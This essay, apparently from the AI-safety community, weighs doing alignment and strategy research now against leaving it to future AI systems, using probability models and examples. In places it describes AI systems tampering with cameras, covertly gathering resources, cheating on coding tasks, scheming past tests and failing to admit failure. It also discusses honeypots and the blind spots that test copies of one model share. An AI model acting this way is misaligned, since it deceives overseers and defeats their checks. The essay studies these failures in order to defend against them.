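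Some opportunities also disappear early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and political leaders serve terms of several years, so people may have to act long before a crisis. Rivals may be willing to share power only while neither knows who will win. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, both may prefer a guaranteed half, but once a side knows it will win, it no longer has that reason to share.

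Finally, people can bring forward the date when AI becomes useful for a problem, perhaps by collecting good training data or writing clear research questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a few months could matter enormously. By Finnveden's corrected figures, having useful AI researchers one month earlier would add 57,500 researcher-years, if dangerous systems did not also arrive a month sooner.

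Alignment is partly an exception of the first kind. People can't leave it to an aligned superintelligence, because they need to solve alignment to build one. They can still leave some of the work to weaker AI systems if they can trust those systems enough to use the results.

### Which questions can wait

In *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar make a general case for leaving work until later. Their subject is AI strategy, the study of how people should manage the transition to advanced AI. They argue that there are more open questions than people have time for, and that AI will eventually provide far more capacity to answer them. Research done now could therefore be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless it helps people before then or improves the AI assistance itself. They conclude that strategy researchers should concentrate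 on decisions people will face early in the transition.

They define this early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its present level. Their rough guess is that this will take five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15.

They would mostly postpone questions such as how to align superintelligence, how to share out distant galaxies, and what laws should govern life alongside superintelligent agents. They would assume that a question about the later period can wait unless someone gives a good reason to work on it now. They would still work on misalignment in earlier systems and on making those systems trustworthy enough to help with later problems. One of their worries is that early AI systems will overwhelm researchers with convincing but worthless output.

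They also favour work on basic concepts, for a reason that fits the multiplicative model. AI systems may learn to do research within existing concepts before they can invent good new ones, so better concepts from people could improve a large amount of AI research. Since any judgement about what can wait may be wrong, the authors recommend a low-effort first attempt at many of the questions they would postpone.

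### How large the discount should be

Ord replied in the comments that the argument works if people know which questions AI systems will answer in time, but that they usually don't know this. A laboratory with powerful AI might not use it for the relevant research. AI might improve more slowly at the kind of thinking that research requires, or people might need the results earlier than they expected.

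Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI systems will do over 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, and a 50 per cent chance that they will do almost none. If the AI work happens, human work on the question keeps less than 1 per cent of its value. Otherwise it keeps all of it. Its expected value is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5

of what it would have been without AI. Even a 90 per cent chance that AI systems will redo the work reduces its value only to about 0.11, or roughly a tenth.

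Halving a project's value often isn't enough to change the decision. Projects differ so much that the best one on a late-stage question may well be more than twice as good as the best one on an early question. Ord therefore thinks the prospect of AI help should affect people's choices but not rule out whole topics.

He also worked out what this means for a whole field. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of work on a question adds the same amount, then one more unit of work is worth

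(importance of the question) × (chance that AI systems won't redo the work) / (work done so far)

The best allocation makes the expected value of adding one more researcher equal for every question. Suppose sixteen researchers have three equally important questions that nobody has worked on before. They think AI systems have no chance of redoing the work on the first, a 50 per cent chance on the second and a 90 per cent chance on the third. They should then assign 10 people to the first question, 5 to the second and 1 to the third. More than a third of the researchers would be working on questions that AI may well answer later, which is much more than a small first attempt.

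Ord considered only two outcomes, overwhelming AI help and almost no help, and said he wasn't sure how best to relax this assumption. One way is to add a middle case in which AI doubles the total amount of work, so that present work keeps half its value. If that has a 30 per cent chance, and there is a 50 per cent chance of no help and a 20 per cent chance that AI multiplies the total by 100, leaving present work a hundredth of its value, then present work keeps 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.65 of its value on average.

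The calculation also assumes that AI systems replace the human work and gain nothing from it. Another commenter pointed out that working on a question can teach people what a good answer looks like and how to automate the work, much as it is easier to hire for a job one knows how to do. Such research would keep some of its value even if AI systems later redid all of it.

### Conditioning on the worlds without assistance

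Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord's mathematics but questioned using a simple discount. If work done now matters only in worlds where AI assistance doesn't arrive in time, people should ask how much it would achieve in those worlds. They look significantly worse to him than worlds with timely assistance, but the same work can achieve either more or less in a worse world.

In the logistic model, suppose assistance has an even chance of arriving, and a project adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a good outcome if assistance doesn't arrive and nothing if it does. The discount method estimates the project's value from the overall chance of a good outcome, then halves that estimate. The conditional method uses the chance of a good outcome if assistance doesn't arrive.

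| Chance of a good outcome with assistance | Chance without assistance | Discount method | Conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.0116 | 0.0015 |
| 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.0097 | 0.0125 |

In the top row, the discount method makes the project look about eight times as valuable as it is, because the world without assistance is so bad that hardly anything helps there. In the bottom row, it makes the project look slightly less valuable than it is, because the world without assistance is still worse but could easily turn out either well or badly.

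Cotton-Barratt was unsure which worlds offer more leverage, but thought this question mattered more than the size of the discount. He added that people may also be able to turn worlds without AI assistance into worlds with it. Ord accepted that conditioning is technically correct and that changing whether assistance arrives could be important, but he wasn't sure how much conditioning would alter his simpler analysis. He found it easy enough to carry out a project while imagining that no advanced AI advice will come, but harder to choose between projects on that assumption.

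They also disagreed about how confident anyone can be that AI will do the work. Cotton-Barratt thought probabilities above 90 per cent are often reasonable, because if AI causes rapid progress in many fields, some things that are hard today will become so easy that somebody will almost certainly do them. Similarly, he argued, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

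Ord thought that such confidence is justified for only a few questions. People outside the laboratories may lack access to the best systems. AI may become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy. An answer may also be needed years before a decision, because new ideas take time to spread.

Part of the difference is that Cotton-Barratt starts from a default in which AI improves strategic thinking in time and then considers departures from it, while Ord gives those departures more weight from the start. Cotton-Barratt said he would bet a substantial part of the available effort on his default, but not all of it. Ord's concern about engineering and philosophy seems especially relevant to alignment research, since researchers may need AI help most with conceptual problems.

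### The same discount for alignment research

People sometimes use the prospect of AI help to argue for alignment research over other work. One such argument is that research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, makes little difference, because aligned AI systems can do the research if alignment succeeds, and there is little hope of shaping the future if alignment fails. Anthony DiGiovanni objects to this argument in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*.

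DiGiovanni replies that the same reasoning applies to alignment research, since leading laboratories also plan to delegate much of it to AI systems. He considers it plausible that companies will align AI on tasks that people can check, because they want useful products. He also finds it plausible that systems that only make predictions, and do not pursue goals of their own, could then help with harder tasks with little risk of a takeover. If so, AI systems would make a lot of present alignment research obsolete.

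The second of these claims now looks less relevant. Purely predictive systems might still be safe, but the laboratories are relying on agents. OpenAI's research organisation, for example, already uses AI agents that carry out long tasks. Research on whether such agents can be trusted is therefore harder to leave to the agents themselves.

DiGiovanni gives three reasons for people to do some alignment research anyway. They need practice to recognise good work and to produce examples for training AI systems. Their attempts also show how hard the problem is, which helps them decide whether to oppose the use of some kinds of AI altogether. And if each generation of AI helps align the next, mistakes in the original human contribution could carry through the whole sequence. But he thinks these reasons apply to s-risk research too, so they can't justify discounting only one of the two fields.

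One commenter replied that they already discount alignment research for this reason. DiGiovanni still thinks alignment research is probably more likely than s-risk research to change the outcome, but thinks people exaggerate the difference. If AI systems had an 80 per cent chance of redoing a piece of s-risk research and a 50 per cent chance of redoing a piece of alignment research, the alignment work would keep about two and a half times as much of its value as the s-risk work. A good enough s-risk project could make up for that difference.

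## The case for spreading effort

Wanting the best chance of a good outcome is not by itself a reason to divide effort among several worlds. In the example with success rates of 0.7 and 0.03, a project for the world where AI assistance works is about seven times as valuable as an equally costly one for the world where it fails. If every further project added as much as the one before, a funder should put all the money into the world where assistance works. Economists call this all-or-nothing answer a corner solution. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving*, an essay on charity, notes that maximising a linear objective always leads to one.

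Any good reason to spread effort has to come from how research works, because the usual reason for diversifying investments doesn't apply. Investors diversify because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. But an added percentage point on the chance of a good outcome is worth the same whichever world it comes from. Someone who spreads effort only to avoid having concentrated on the wrong world therefore accepts a lower chance of success.

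### Diminishing returns and a rule for dividing effort

The first people to study a problem usually find the easiest results. Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems, under which each doubling of resources adds the same benefit over a reasonable range.

Call effort aimed at the world where AI assistance works "assistance work", and effort aimed at the world where it fails "fallback work". Let a be the number of researchers working on a world, and suppose they add k × ln(a) to the log-odds of success there. If the changes are small, the slope of the logistic curve stays about the same, and the gain in overall probability is

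gain ≈ k × (w₁ ln a₁ + w₂ ln a₂)

where w is the probability of the world times p(1 − p). One more researcher on a world adds about k × w/a. As in Ord's calculation for a whole field, the best division makes this equal in both worlds, which means that

a₁/a₂ = w₁/w₂

So the effort spent on each world should be proportional to its probability times its leverage, as long as leverage is compared at equal levels of effort. The same derivation works for any number of worlds.

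In the example, w is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105 for assistance work and 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.0146 for fallback work. Out of 100 researchers, about 88 should do assistance work and 12 fallback work. The table shows how the split changes when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Assistance work | Fallback work |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88% | 12% |
| Success with assistance is 0.9 | 76% | 24% |
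| Success with assistance is 0.97 | 50% | 50% |
| Success without assistance is 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| Probability that assistance works is 12% | 50% | 50% |
| Assistance work adds twice as much to the log-odds | 94% | 6% |
| Returns diminish more slowly (square root of effort) | 98% | 2% |
| Returns diminish faster (towards a ceiling, as −1/effort) | 73% | 27% |

People sometimes divide effort in proportion to the chance that each approach is the best. This shortcut goes wrong when approaches differ in how much they would achieve. Suppose one approach has a 10 per cent chance of working, and another has a 1 per cent chance but would achieve ten times as much. They deserve equal effort, but the shortcut gives the more likely one about 91 per cent.

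One weakness of the rule is that its answer depends on what counts as a separate line of work. Suppose fallback work consists of four separate approaches, each with its own easy early results and each as productive as the single one in the example. The rule would then give about 9 researchers to each, or 36 per cent of the field in total. Splitting assistance work in the same way would shift the shares back towards it. If the field also works on making assistance succeed in the first place, which had the largest gain in the earlier calculation, the shares become 58 per cent for that work, 37 per cent for assistance work and 5 per cent for a single line of fallback work. Because the number of separate lines is unknown, the 88 to 12 split is only an illustration.

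A moderately wrong split does little harm. With 95 researchers on assistance work and 5 on fallback work, the field does as well as a perfectly divided field with 4 per cent fewer people. The equivalent loss of people is 18 per cent for a split of 99 to 1 and 28 per cent for an even split. In this example, dividing effort equally is therefore a bigger mistake than nearly ignoring the world where assistance fails.

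In *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, Anders Sandberg reached a similar result by simulation. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson's point that perhaps 100 times as many people worked on ordinary AI scenarios as on scenarios in which scientists emulate human brains, although ordinary AI was probably not 100 times as likely. Sandberg assumed that the benefit grows with the square root of the effort spent on whichever scenario comes true. With two scenarios of known but randomly chosen probabilities, an even split produced 71% of the benefit possible with perfect foresight, and favouring the more likely scenario produced up to 80%. He had expected spreading effort to do better.

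### Uncertain estimates

In Sandberg's first simulation, the planner knew the true probabilities, which nobody knows for AI. When he replaced them with pure noise, an even split became the best choice. When he used estimates that were half truth and half noise, the best strategy was about as concentrated as with the true probabilities. So estimates don't need to be very accurate to justify concentrating effort, but they do need to contain some information about the true probabilities.

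The approach that looks best is also likely to be overestimated. Suppose ten approaches each have a true value of 1, and people's estimates have a standard error of 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates will then be about 1.8 on average, although the approach behind it is no better than the others. *We can do better than argmax*, an essay on how communities should set priorities, uses this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, as an argument for spreading effort. By itself, the effect only justifies trusting high estimates less. With constant returns, the approach with the best corrected estimate should still get all the effort. But the correction narrows the gaps between estimates, so once returns diminish, effort should be split more evenly.

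Spreading effort can also show people which approaches work. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different angles, so that much of the field could move to whichever one did best. Suppose each of ten approaches has an independent 10 per cent chance of working, and one researcher can find out in a year whether an approach works. A field of 100 people that immediately commits to one approach has a 10 per cent chance of choosing one that works. If it first assigns one person to test each approach, using ten researcher-years in total, it has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

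Researchers can rarely tell within a year whether an approach to alignment can work, so the real benefit is smaller. Sandberg also modelled learning, though his planner learned which scenario was likely, not which approach worked. He found that putting effort into learning this was surprisingly inefficient unless the information was easy to get, because better probabilities improved the result only slightly. Switching also has drawbacks, and *We can do better than argmax* mentions people who lost years by changing fields whenever the ranking changed.

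Fallback work probably needs deliberate exploration more than AI assistance does. Laboratories will learn a good deal about AI assistance just by using it, but no one will find out whether a neglected alternative works unless somebody tries it.

### One researcher and the whole field

The proportional rule applies to the whole field's effort, including work that other people are already doing. A single researcher is too small a part of the field to change the returns much, so their own choice is nearly linear. The corner solution is therefore right for them, and they should work entirely on whichever area gains most from one more researcher. If 95 of 100 researchers do assistance work, the next one adds about 2.6 times as much by joining the five who do fallback work.

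Differences in skill can reverse this. A researcher who is three times as productive at assistance work should still choose it, even when the field is split 95 to 5 in its favor. At 88 to 12, the next researcher of average skill adds the same in either place, so even a small difference in skill should decide which to choose. Someone who is excellent at mathematics and poor at running experiments can justify doing theory without arguing that AI assistance will fail.

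*We can do better than argmax* describes what happens when people ignore the difference between one person's choice and the whole field's. In mathematics, "argmax" means the option with the highest value. If everyone follows the same published ranking to the same top option, that option runs short of mentors, and many people end up in work that doesn't suit them. Some people then adjust their beliefs, for example about when advanced AI will arrive, to make their own project look like the top option. The essay recommends "softmax", a formula that gives every option a share of effort, with exponentially larger shares for better options. A "temperature" setting keeps the shares nearly equal at first and concentrates them as people learn more.

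The essay concedes that argmax would give the same benefits if people applied it to the whole field at once and accounted for skills, crowding and exploration. It argues for softmax on the grounds that people can't do that calculation well. That may be true, but the softmax formula gives no way to choose the temperature, while the proportional rule at least ties the shares to how quickly returns diminish.

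Unlike a single researcher, a large funder moves the field along the curve, so it has to consider what the tenth or hundredth researcher would add. The curve may not be smooth. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that standard ways of assessing charities assume, wrongly in many cases, that benefits rise smoothly with the scale of the work. A research group might achieve almost nothing with two people and a great deal with six. In that case, twelve fallback researchers should form two groups of six, because splitting them into six pairs would waste most of their effort.

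### Convenient assumptions

Researchers who choose to work on the worlds where their effort matters can come to believe that they live in one. In 2022, Yudkowsky described how this happens. A researcher runs into an unpleasant fact, reasons that everyone is doomed if it is true, and carries on as though it were false, then does the same with the next one. Four independent assumptions with a 50 per cent chance each leave only a 6 per cent chance that the plan fits the real world. Yudkowsky thought that a person could reasonably make at most one such assumption, and that people who make them usually don't keep count.

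He also expected that if humanity survives, it will be because something went unexpectedly well and people who had been planning for the real situation were ready to use it. He thought people who had bet on one particular miracle would probably miss a different one.

Bensinger similarly complained that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was relying on optimistic assumptions, such as that the first very powerful systems would be safe by default. He said their research would be useless in the world MIRI considered most likely. He preferred long shots that would help in that world if they succeeded, though he still wanted some effort on both kinds of research.

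Multiplying the assumptions' separate probabilities is correct only if the assumptions are independent. If the first of four assumptions has a 50 per cent chance of holding, and each of the others has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, there is a 26 per cent chance that all four hold. Even so, a plan with four assumptions needs much more leverage than a plan with one, and people can check whether it has enough only if they include the probabilities in their calculation.

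*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* agrees that people shouldn't plan around whatever unlikely event would be most comfortable, but it distinguishes such events from things that have to work if humanity is to survive at all. If every route to a good outcome requires laboratories to act on safety research, the chance that they will do so scales the value of every project by the same factor and can't change which one is best, whereas an assumption that only one plan needs reduces the value of that plan alone. *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* adds that if success requires several unprecedented things to go right, every successful scenario will look unrealistic, so planners who discard unrealistic scenarios will discard all the successful ones.

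One commenter on *Don't die with dignity* worried about 100 people without shared leadership each pursuing a different way to win, often at cross-purposes. Another noted that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to come up with than one that solves the problem, so a few rash people could outweigh many careful ones. The author replied that the bigger problem is that too few people try to make good plans at all.

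The leverage argument is vulnerable to the same mistake, because assistance succeeds only if the research is correct, timely and used. If each of these conditions has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, assistance succeeds about half the time, as in the example. But suppose someone's 50 per cent estimate covers only whether the research is correct, and the other two conditions also have a 50 per cent chance each. Then assistance succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time, and the best division of effort is roughly even.

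### Research for the worst case

Some research tries to avoid betting on a particular world. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano set out to find training methods that would prevent an AI system from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, whatever neural networks turn out to be like. Most methods depend on facts that are still unknown, such as how networks generalise and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted a method for which he could not describe any plausible way such a failure could happen. It also had to be competitive, meaning that developers could use it without losing much performance.

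Christiano alternated between proposing a method and looking for a story in which it fails. In one simple method, an AI system predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out various plans, and people rate the predicted videos. In his story of failure, the system understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that covertly gathers resources and tampers with the cameras so that they show fake scenes that look better than any real outcome. Christiano didn't know how likely this was, but he could see no contradiction in the story, so he rejected the method and looked for another.

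He next considered giving the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they had missed. This failed in a story where the system's predictions depended on events off camera that the assistants could not explain. Another method failed in a story where the system simulates the world atom by atom. He noticed that this story was impossible as told, because a system can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes its own computer. But a more complicated version still seemed to work as a counterexample.

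Christiano guessed that he had a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method that survived this process. If he failed, he expected to learn which simple cases make alignment hard, which would also be useful. He could also test ideas quickly, because thinking of one way a method could fail takes much less time than measuring how it behaves in practice.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares planning for the worst case to cryptography. A cryptographer assumes that somebody is reading every message, even though this is usually false. A code that works under that assumption also works when nobody is reading. If she can't find one, she learns that people need another way to keep their messages private.

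A worst-case solution would work in many technical scenarios, but it would not help if laboratories ignored it or if it arrived too late. Research on it might also lose much of its value if AI systems could soon do the same theoretical work. But developers would need a method that prevents deception before they could trust AI systems with that work.

Christiano recommended that the field pursue theoretical and applied work in parallel, while he himself concentrated on theory. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He also expected applied work eventually to need orders of magnitude more investment than theory.

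### Work that helps in several worlds

Many projects have some value whether or not AI assistance succeeds. People who learn to judge alignment research could supervise AI systems doing it or, if assistance fails, do it themselves. A slowdown would give both people and AI systems more time. All such work could be called robust, but that may not be enough reason to prefer it.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends evaluating strategies across several plausible futures, which helps expose a plan that works in only one. But a strategy can do acceptably in every future and still be a poor choice. In the earlier example, a project that helps equally in both worlds beats a specialised one only if being general reduces its effect by less than about 12 per cent. The reduction can be larger in the world where assistance fails. A project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds where assistance works and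 only 0.05 where it fails gains 0.0112, still more than the specialised project's 0.0105. A project should therefore be called "robust" only if it is nearly as good as the specialised alternative in the world where effort matters most. A moderately useful project is better than a specialised one only if the specialised work is already crowded.

Training people to judge research may not meet this standard. If AI systems soon become reliable judges, the extra people will matter much less in the worlds where AI assistance works, and those worlds accounted for most of the value of training them.

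A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay on uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, expects most work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI arrives late, but expects work aimed at a late arrival to be less useful if it arrives early. For example, a safeguard that a developer can install in a month is still useful after ten years, but a ten-year research programme may have produced little after two. If that is right, uncertainty about timing favours preparing for an early arrival.

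A strategy published by Raemon, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, shows how one person can combine a main bet with attention to other worlds. Raemon aims for a future in which the world agrees to a half-hearted pause that buys at least a few years, researchers work out how to do a lot of alignment research very quickly, and leaders communicate well enough to make careful decisions about deploying AI. The strategy also keeps three nearby worlds in view:

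- There is no pause, so the research has to go even faster.
- There is a very long pause, so researchers can be more careful, but countries have to keep cooperating for decades.
- Nobody fully solves alignment before superintelligence arrives, and enhanced humans have to get by alongside many partly aligned systems.

If each of the three parts of the main target had a 50 per cent chance given the others, the whole would have a 12.5 per cent chance. But finding faster ways to do alignment research would help with or without a pause. Raemon has worked on this for about two years, partly by exploring how to use language models in research, but doubts that people can hand everything over to AI. Raemon thinks the work may need someone with strong philosophical skills to stay involved until close to the end, and that relying on AI systems tends to weaken people's judgement without their noticing.

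For now Raemon is concentrating on alerting the public to the danger, which helps mainly if it leads to a pause or better government decisions. One commenter replied that there will plausibly be no pause, and that more people should prepare for that than just those at Redwood and perhaps Anthropic. Both can be right, since Raemon is deciding what one person should do and the commenter is describing a gap in the field.

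## Which preparation makes AI research more useful

Premise 2 of the leverage argument is that what people prepare now changes how useful AI labour will be. This preparation could be problem statements, evaluation methods, research agendas, training data, or pipelines (automated sequences of research steps). It supports the premise only if it improves the research AI systems do and isn't obviated work, meaning work they could soon do for themselves.

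### Research that people can check

How much preparation AI researchers need depends partly on how easily people can judge their results. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds on this basis.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a measurement improved | Reducing how often a model flatters users or cheats on tests |
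| Normal science | They check experiments, predictions and proofs | Finding out whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
| Conceptual | They think and argue about it | Defining agency, describing new threats, making the overall case that a system is safe |

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how people can judge it, not by how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also move from one kind to another. Deceptive alignment was mostly a topic for theorists until models became capable enough for experiments on it.

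Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds of research. Scientists have a good record of judging experimental work, and alignment researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed, which biologists can't do with animals. Philosophy and futurism have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

He therefore proposes automating the checkable research first, and using much of it to make conceptual research easier to judge. For example, AI researchers could help test supervision methods on recent string theory results that an AI system didn't see in training. Physicists from other fields would try to reproduce the results with the system's help. If one way of supervising the system reliably leads them to the right answers, it might also work for research that nobody can check directly. Philosophy has fewer agreed answers, but experimenters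 could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find readers who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those readers notice the mistakes.

The plan would be circular if people needed a lot of new conceptual research before they could build the AI researchers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they don't, much as someone could build an AI physicist without first doing much physics.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) see a problem even with the checkable part. They start from the premise that an alignment programme has to end in an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures and judge how strong that evidence is. That judgement is difficult even if every experiment behind it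 is sound.

Combining the experiments' results is also difficult. Suppose each of ten tests would miss a schemer half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1 per cent. If the tests all have the same blind spot, the chance is 50 per cent. Copies of one AI model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand experiments run by such copies may provide much less evidence than they seem to.

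### Choosing problems to hand over

Some problems suit AI labour better than others. Five questions help to compare them:

- How easily can worthless work pass for progress? Some methods for interpreting a model's internals could explain 40 to 60 per cent of a behaviour, which looked impressive, but safety may depend on explaining 99 per cent or more.
- Can many systems work on it at once? Experiments on controlling untrusted models are easy to run side by side. Theoretical work on agency often has one central obstacle that holds up everything else.
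- Does it contain short tasks? AI systems can take over a task of a few hours before they can take over one that lasts weeks. Many systems can build training environments in parallel, for instance, but each environment may still take a long time.
- How directly does it lead to aligned superintelligence? Making a model resist every malicious input may be a much slower way to prevent scheming than finding and protecting the parts that represent its goals.
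- Will laboratories see the point of it? They will probably direct most of the AI labour, and are unlikely to spend it on mathematics that their staff find obscure.

The answers can conflict, since a theoretical problem may be the most direct route to alignment but do badly on every other question. Preparation can improve some of the answers, because people can find better measures, divide a problem into shorter tasks, or explain its importance to laboratory staff. They can do much less about steps that have to happen one after another.

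### Turning concerns into questions

A problem statement turns a vague concern into a question precise enough that an AI team can work on it and people can recognise an answer. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa (2026) argues that three of the five research agendas he works with are stuck at this step, because their researchers have not yet found the right precise questions.

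Africa divides alignment research into four categories. In March 2026, he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified engineering within 6 to 12 months, and more open-ended technical work, such as finding a new proof strategy, to follow more slowly. He expected people to remain essential for at least 18 months in the other two, making concerns precise and deciding which research matters. An AI can suggest twenty definitions of "deceptive alignment", but a person still has to decide which captures the worry. Africa thought this kind of help might roughly double researchers' progress.

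He admits that there is little quantitative evidence on this category, and his forecast relies heavily on what researchers at laboratories and elsewhere have said. Some of his evidence on other categories also soon went out of date. He cited a score of 37.5 per cent for the best model on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This improvement is a reason not to plan on AI remaining bad at writing precise problem statements for long, although it doesn't show that AI can write them, because the FrontierMath problems were already precisely stated.

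The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* also disputes that alignment research will speed up simply because AI systems become more capable. If the paper is right about what holds the research back, problem statements are among the most useful things people can prepare.

### One problem, worked through

If somebody asks an AI team to "find out whether a model has learned the wrong goal", the team could just ask the model what its goal is and report the answer. A better problem statement would rule this out.

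A hypothetical company trains models to handle customer complaints and rewards them for high customer ratings. The company wants the models to fix people's problems, but a model could learn to aim for high ratings instead. During training, customers give high ratings only when their problem is fixed, so the two goals lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour later, when a customer can't tell that a promised refund never went through. The company wants a method that uses a model and its training data to predict what the model will do in such cases. The numbers below are invented.

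A model has **learned the wrong goal** if it can fix the problem but usually goes for the high rating when the two goals require different actions. Requiring that it can fix the problem excludes models that are merely incompetent.

To make test models with known goals, people choose 20 pairs of goals, each with an intended goal, such as fixing problems, and a wrong one, such as getting high ratings. They train ten models for each pair, giving five extra training towards the intended goal and five towards the wrong one. The trainers then observe every model in situations where the two goals would lead to different behavior, and replace any that didn't learn the expected goal. The AI team never sees these situations.

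The AI team develops its method on 12 of the pairs, or 120 models. The other 80 models are held out on computers the team can't access. To pass, a method must identify at least 36 of the 40 held-out models with the wrong goal and wrongly flag no more than 2 of the other 40.

*Takes on Automating Alignment* recommends keeping such material out of reach and adding honeypots, which are tempting opportunities to cheat. For example, a file could seem to contain the held-out answers but list false ones. If a method reproduces the false answers, people know it took them from the file. Varying the final tests also helps. When Anthropic had AI systems look for ways to reduce deception and other failures, it tested the best method on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit of longer conversations.

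**Known false solutions.** The statement lists methods that look promising but don't answer the question, with a check for each.

| False solution | Why it fails | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the training scores | Both goals earn the same reward | Include models with equal scores and different goals |
| Ask the model about its goal | It may have learned to give the approved answer | Include models that describe the intended goal but pursue the wrong one |
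| Look for traces of the extra training | Models in ordinary use won't have them | Include models that picked up either goal without extra training |
| Look for mistakes | Incompetent models also make them | Include incompetent models with the intended goal |

**Stopping rule.** The team stops when a method passes, after five attempts at the held-out test, or when the computing budget runs out. If a method passes, people try it on a fresh set of models before accepting it. A report that nothing worked counts as a proper result, because nobody knows in advance whether this problem has a solution and AI systems often don't admit failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time by default.

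A method could pass and still fail to detect a schemer, because the test models aren't trying to hide their goals from it. The company would need a different set of models to test whether the method can detect schemers.

An AI system could probably write most of this statement today if someone gave it the headings. It would be more impressive if the system noticed, without prompting, that a method might detect the extra training instead of the goal. Researchers could measure this ability by giving AI systems flawed problem statements and counting how many flaws they find.

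### What a poor measure does

Now suppose that AI teams propose 10,000 methods for detecting wrong goals, of which 10 work, and that people have time to examine 50 closely. All the working methods pass the held-out test, but so do 5 per cent of the others. About 510 methods pass, and people will find about one working method among the 50 they examine.

With ten times as much AI labour, about 5,100 methods would pass, including 100 that work. People would still find only about one, because the proportion that work is the same. If instead a better test let through only 0.1 per cent of the worthless methods, about 20 of the original 10,000 would pass. People could examine them all and find all 10 that work, about ten times as many as they would find with the extra AI labour.

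A test this poor is easy to build. If a method passes by correctly classifying at least eight of ten held-out models, random guessing will pass 5.5 per cent of the time.

More test models would fix that problem, but if people made them all in the same way, a method could still score perfectly by looking for traces of the extra training. AI systems that search hard for a high score are likely to find such shortcuts. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that if developers train AI systems on human reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice.

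This example gives a stronger reason to prepare than the multiplicative model does, since extra AI labour is useless here until the measure improves.

### Testing judgement on work that nobody can check

Conceptual and strategic work may have no measure as clear as a count of correctly classified models, but people could still test the AI systems to decide how far to trust their judgement. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt considers how to do this before "deferring" to AI systems, which means letting them do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions.

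Greenblatt hopes the first AI systems that people defer to won't have to be perfect. If they are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will build successors that are better in all three respects, and those successors will do the same. He calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "basin of good deference". A small difference at the start could matter a great deal. If each generation has 20 per cent fewer flaws than the last, about 11 per cent of the original number remain after ten generations, but if each has 20 per cent more, there are about six times as many as at the start.

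Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not about how easy it is to reach. Scheming systems are outside it. He suggests aiming for systems whose judgement and safety research are competitive with top human experts' and remain so through the equivalent of decades of work. These systems would also have to keep improving alignment as capabilities advance, while dealing with threats such as a rival's misaligned AI. He tentatively puts their chance of managing all this above 90 per cent if they get a good start, even with a lead of only about a month.

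He suggests several ways to test whether systems are ready:

- Remove what people have learned about some field from the training data, and see whether the systems make sensible progress in it on their own.
- Give them real safety projects. If the plan is to defer for five months, people could first run a one-month trial on less dangerous work.
- Ask them to reproduce or improve on unpublished research. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies s-risks, both have some that resembles the hardest work to check.
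- Ask systems that have had no training in forecasting to predict events as well as they can, with plenty of resources. A system that is really trying might train a copy of itself for the job.
- Use honeypots to find out whether they take an easy route to a high score when they know that people wouldn't want it.

Researchers could also train several systems under weaker and stronger supervision and compare them on tasks that people can still check. If the systems with weaker supervision do much worse, researchers have little reason to trust any of them on tasks that nobody can supervise well. If the difference is small, the systems' good behaviour is more likely to carry over to those tasks.

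Greenblatt warns that developers may end up with systems that are good at the tests and little else. He recommends improving systems on one set of tests, checking them on a very different set, and preferring methods that people understand well enough to explain why they work. Even then, experts may need years to judge a project that would have taken people years. A scheming system could also behave well in every test, so he assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by other means.

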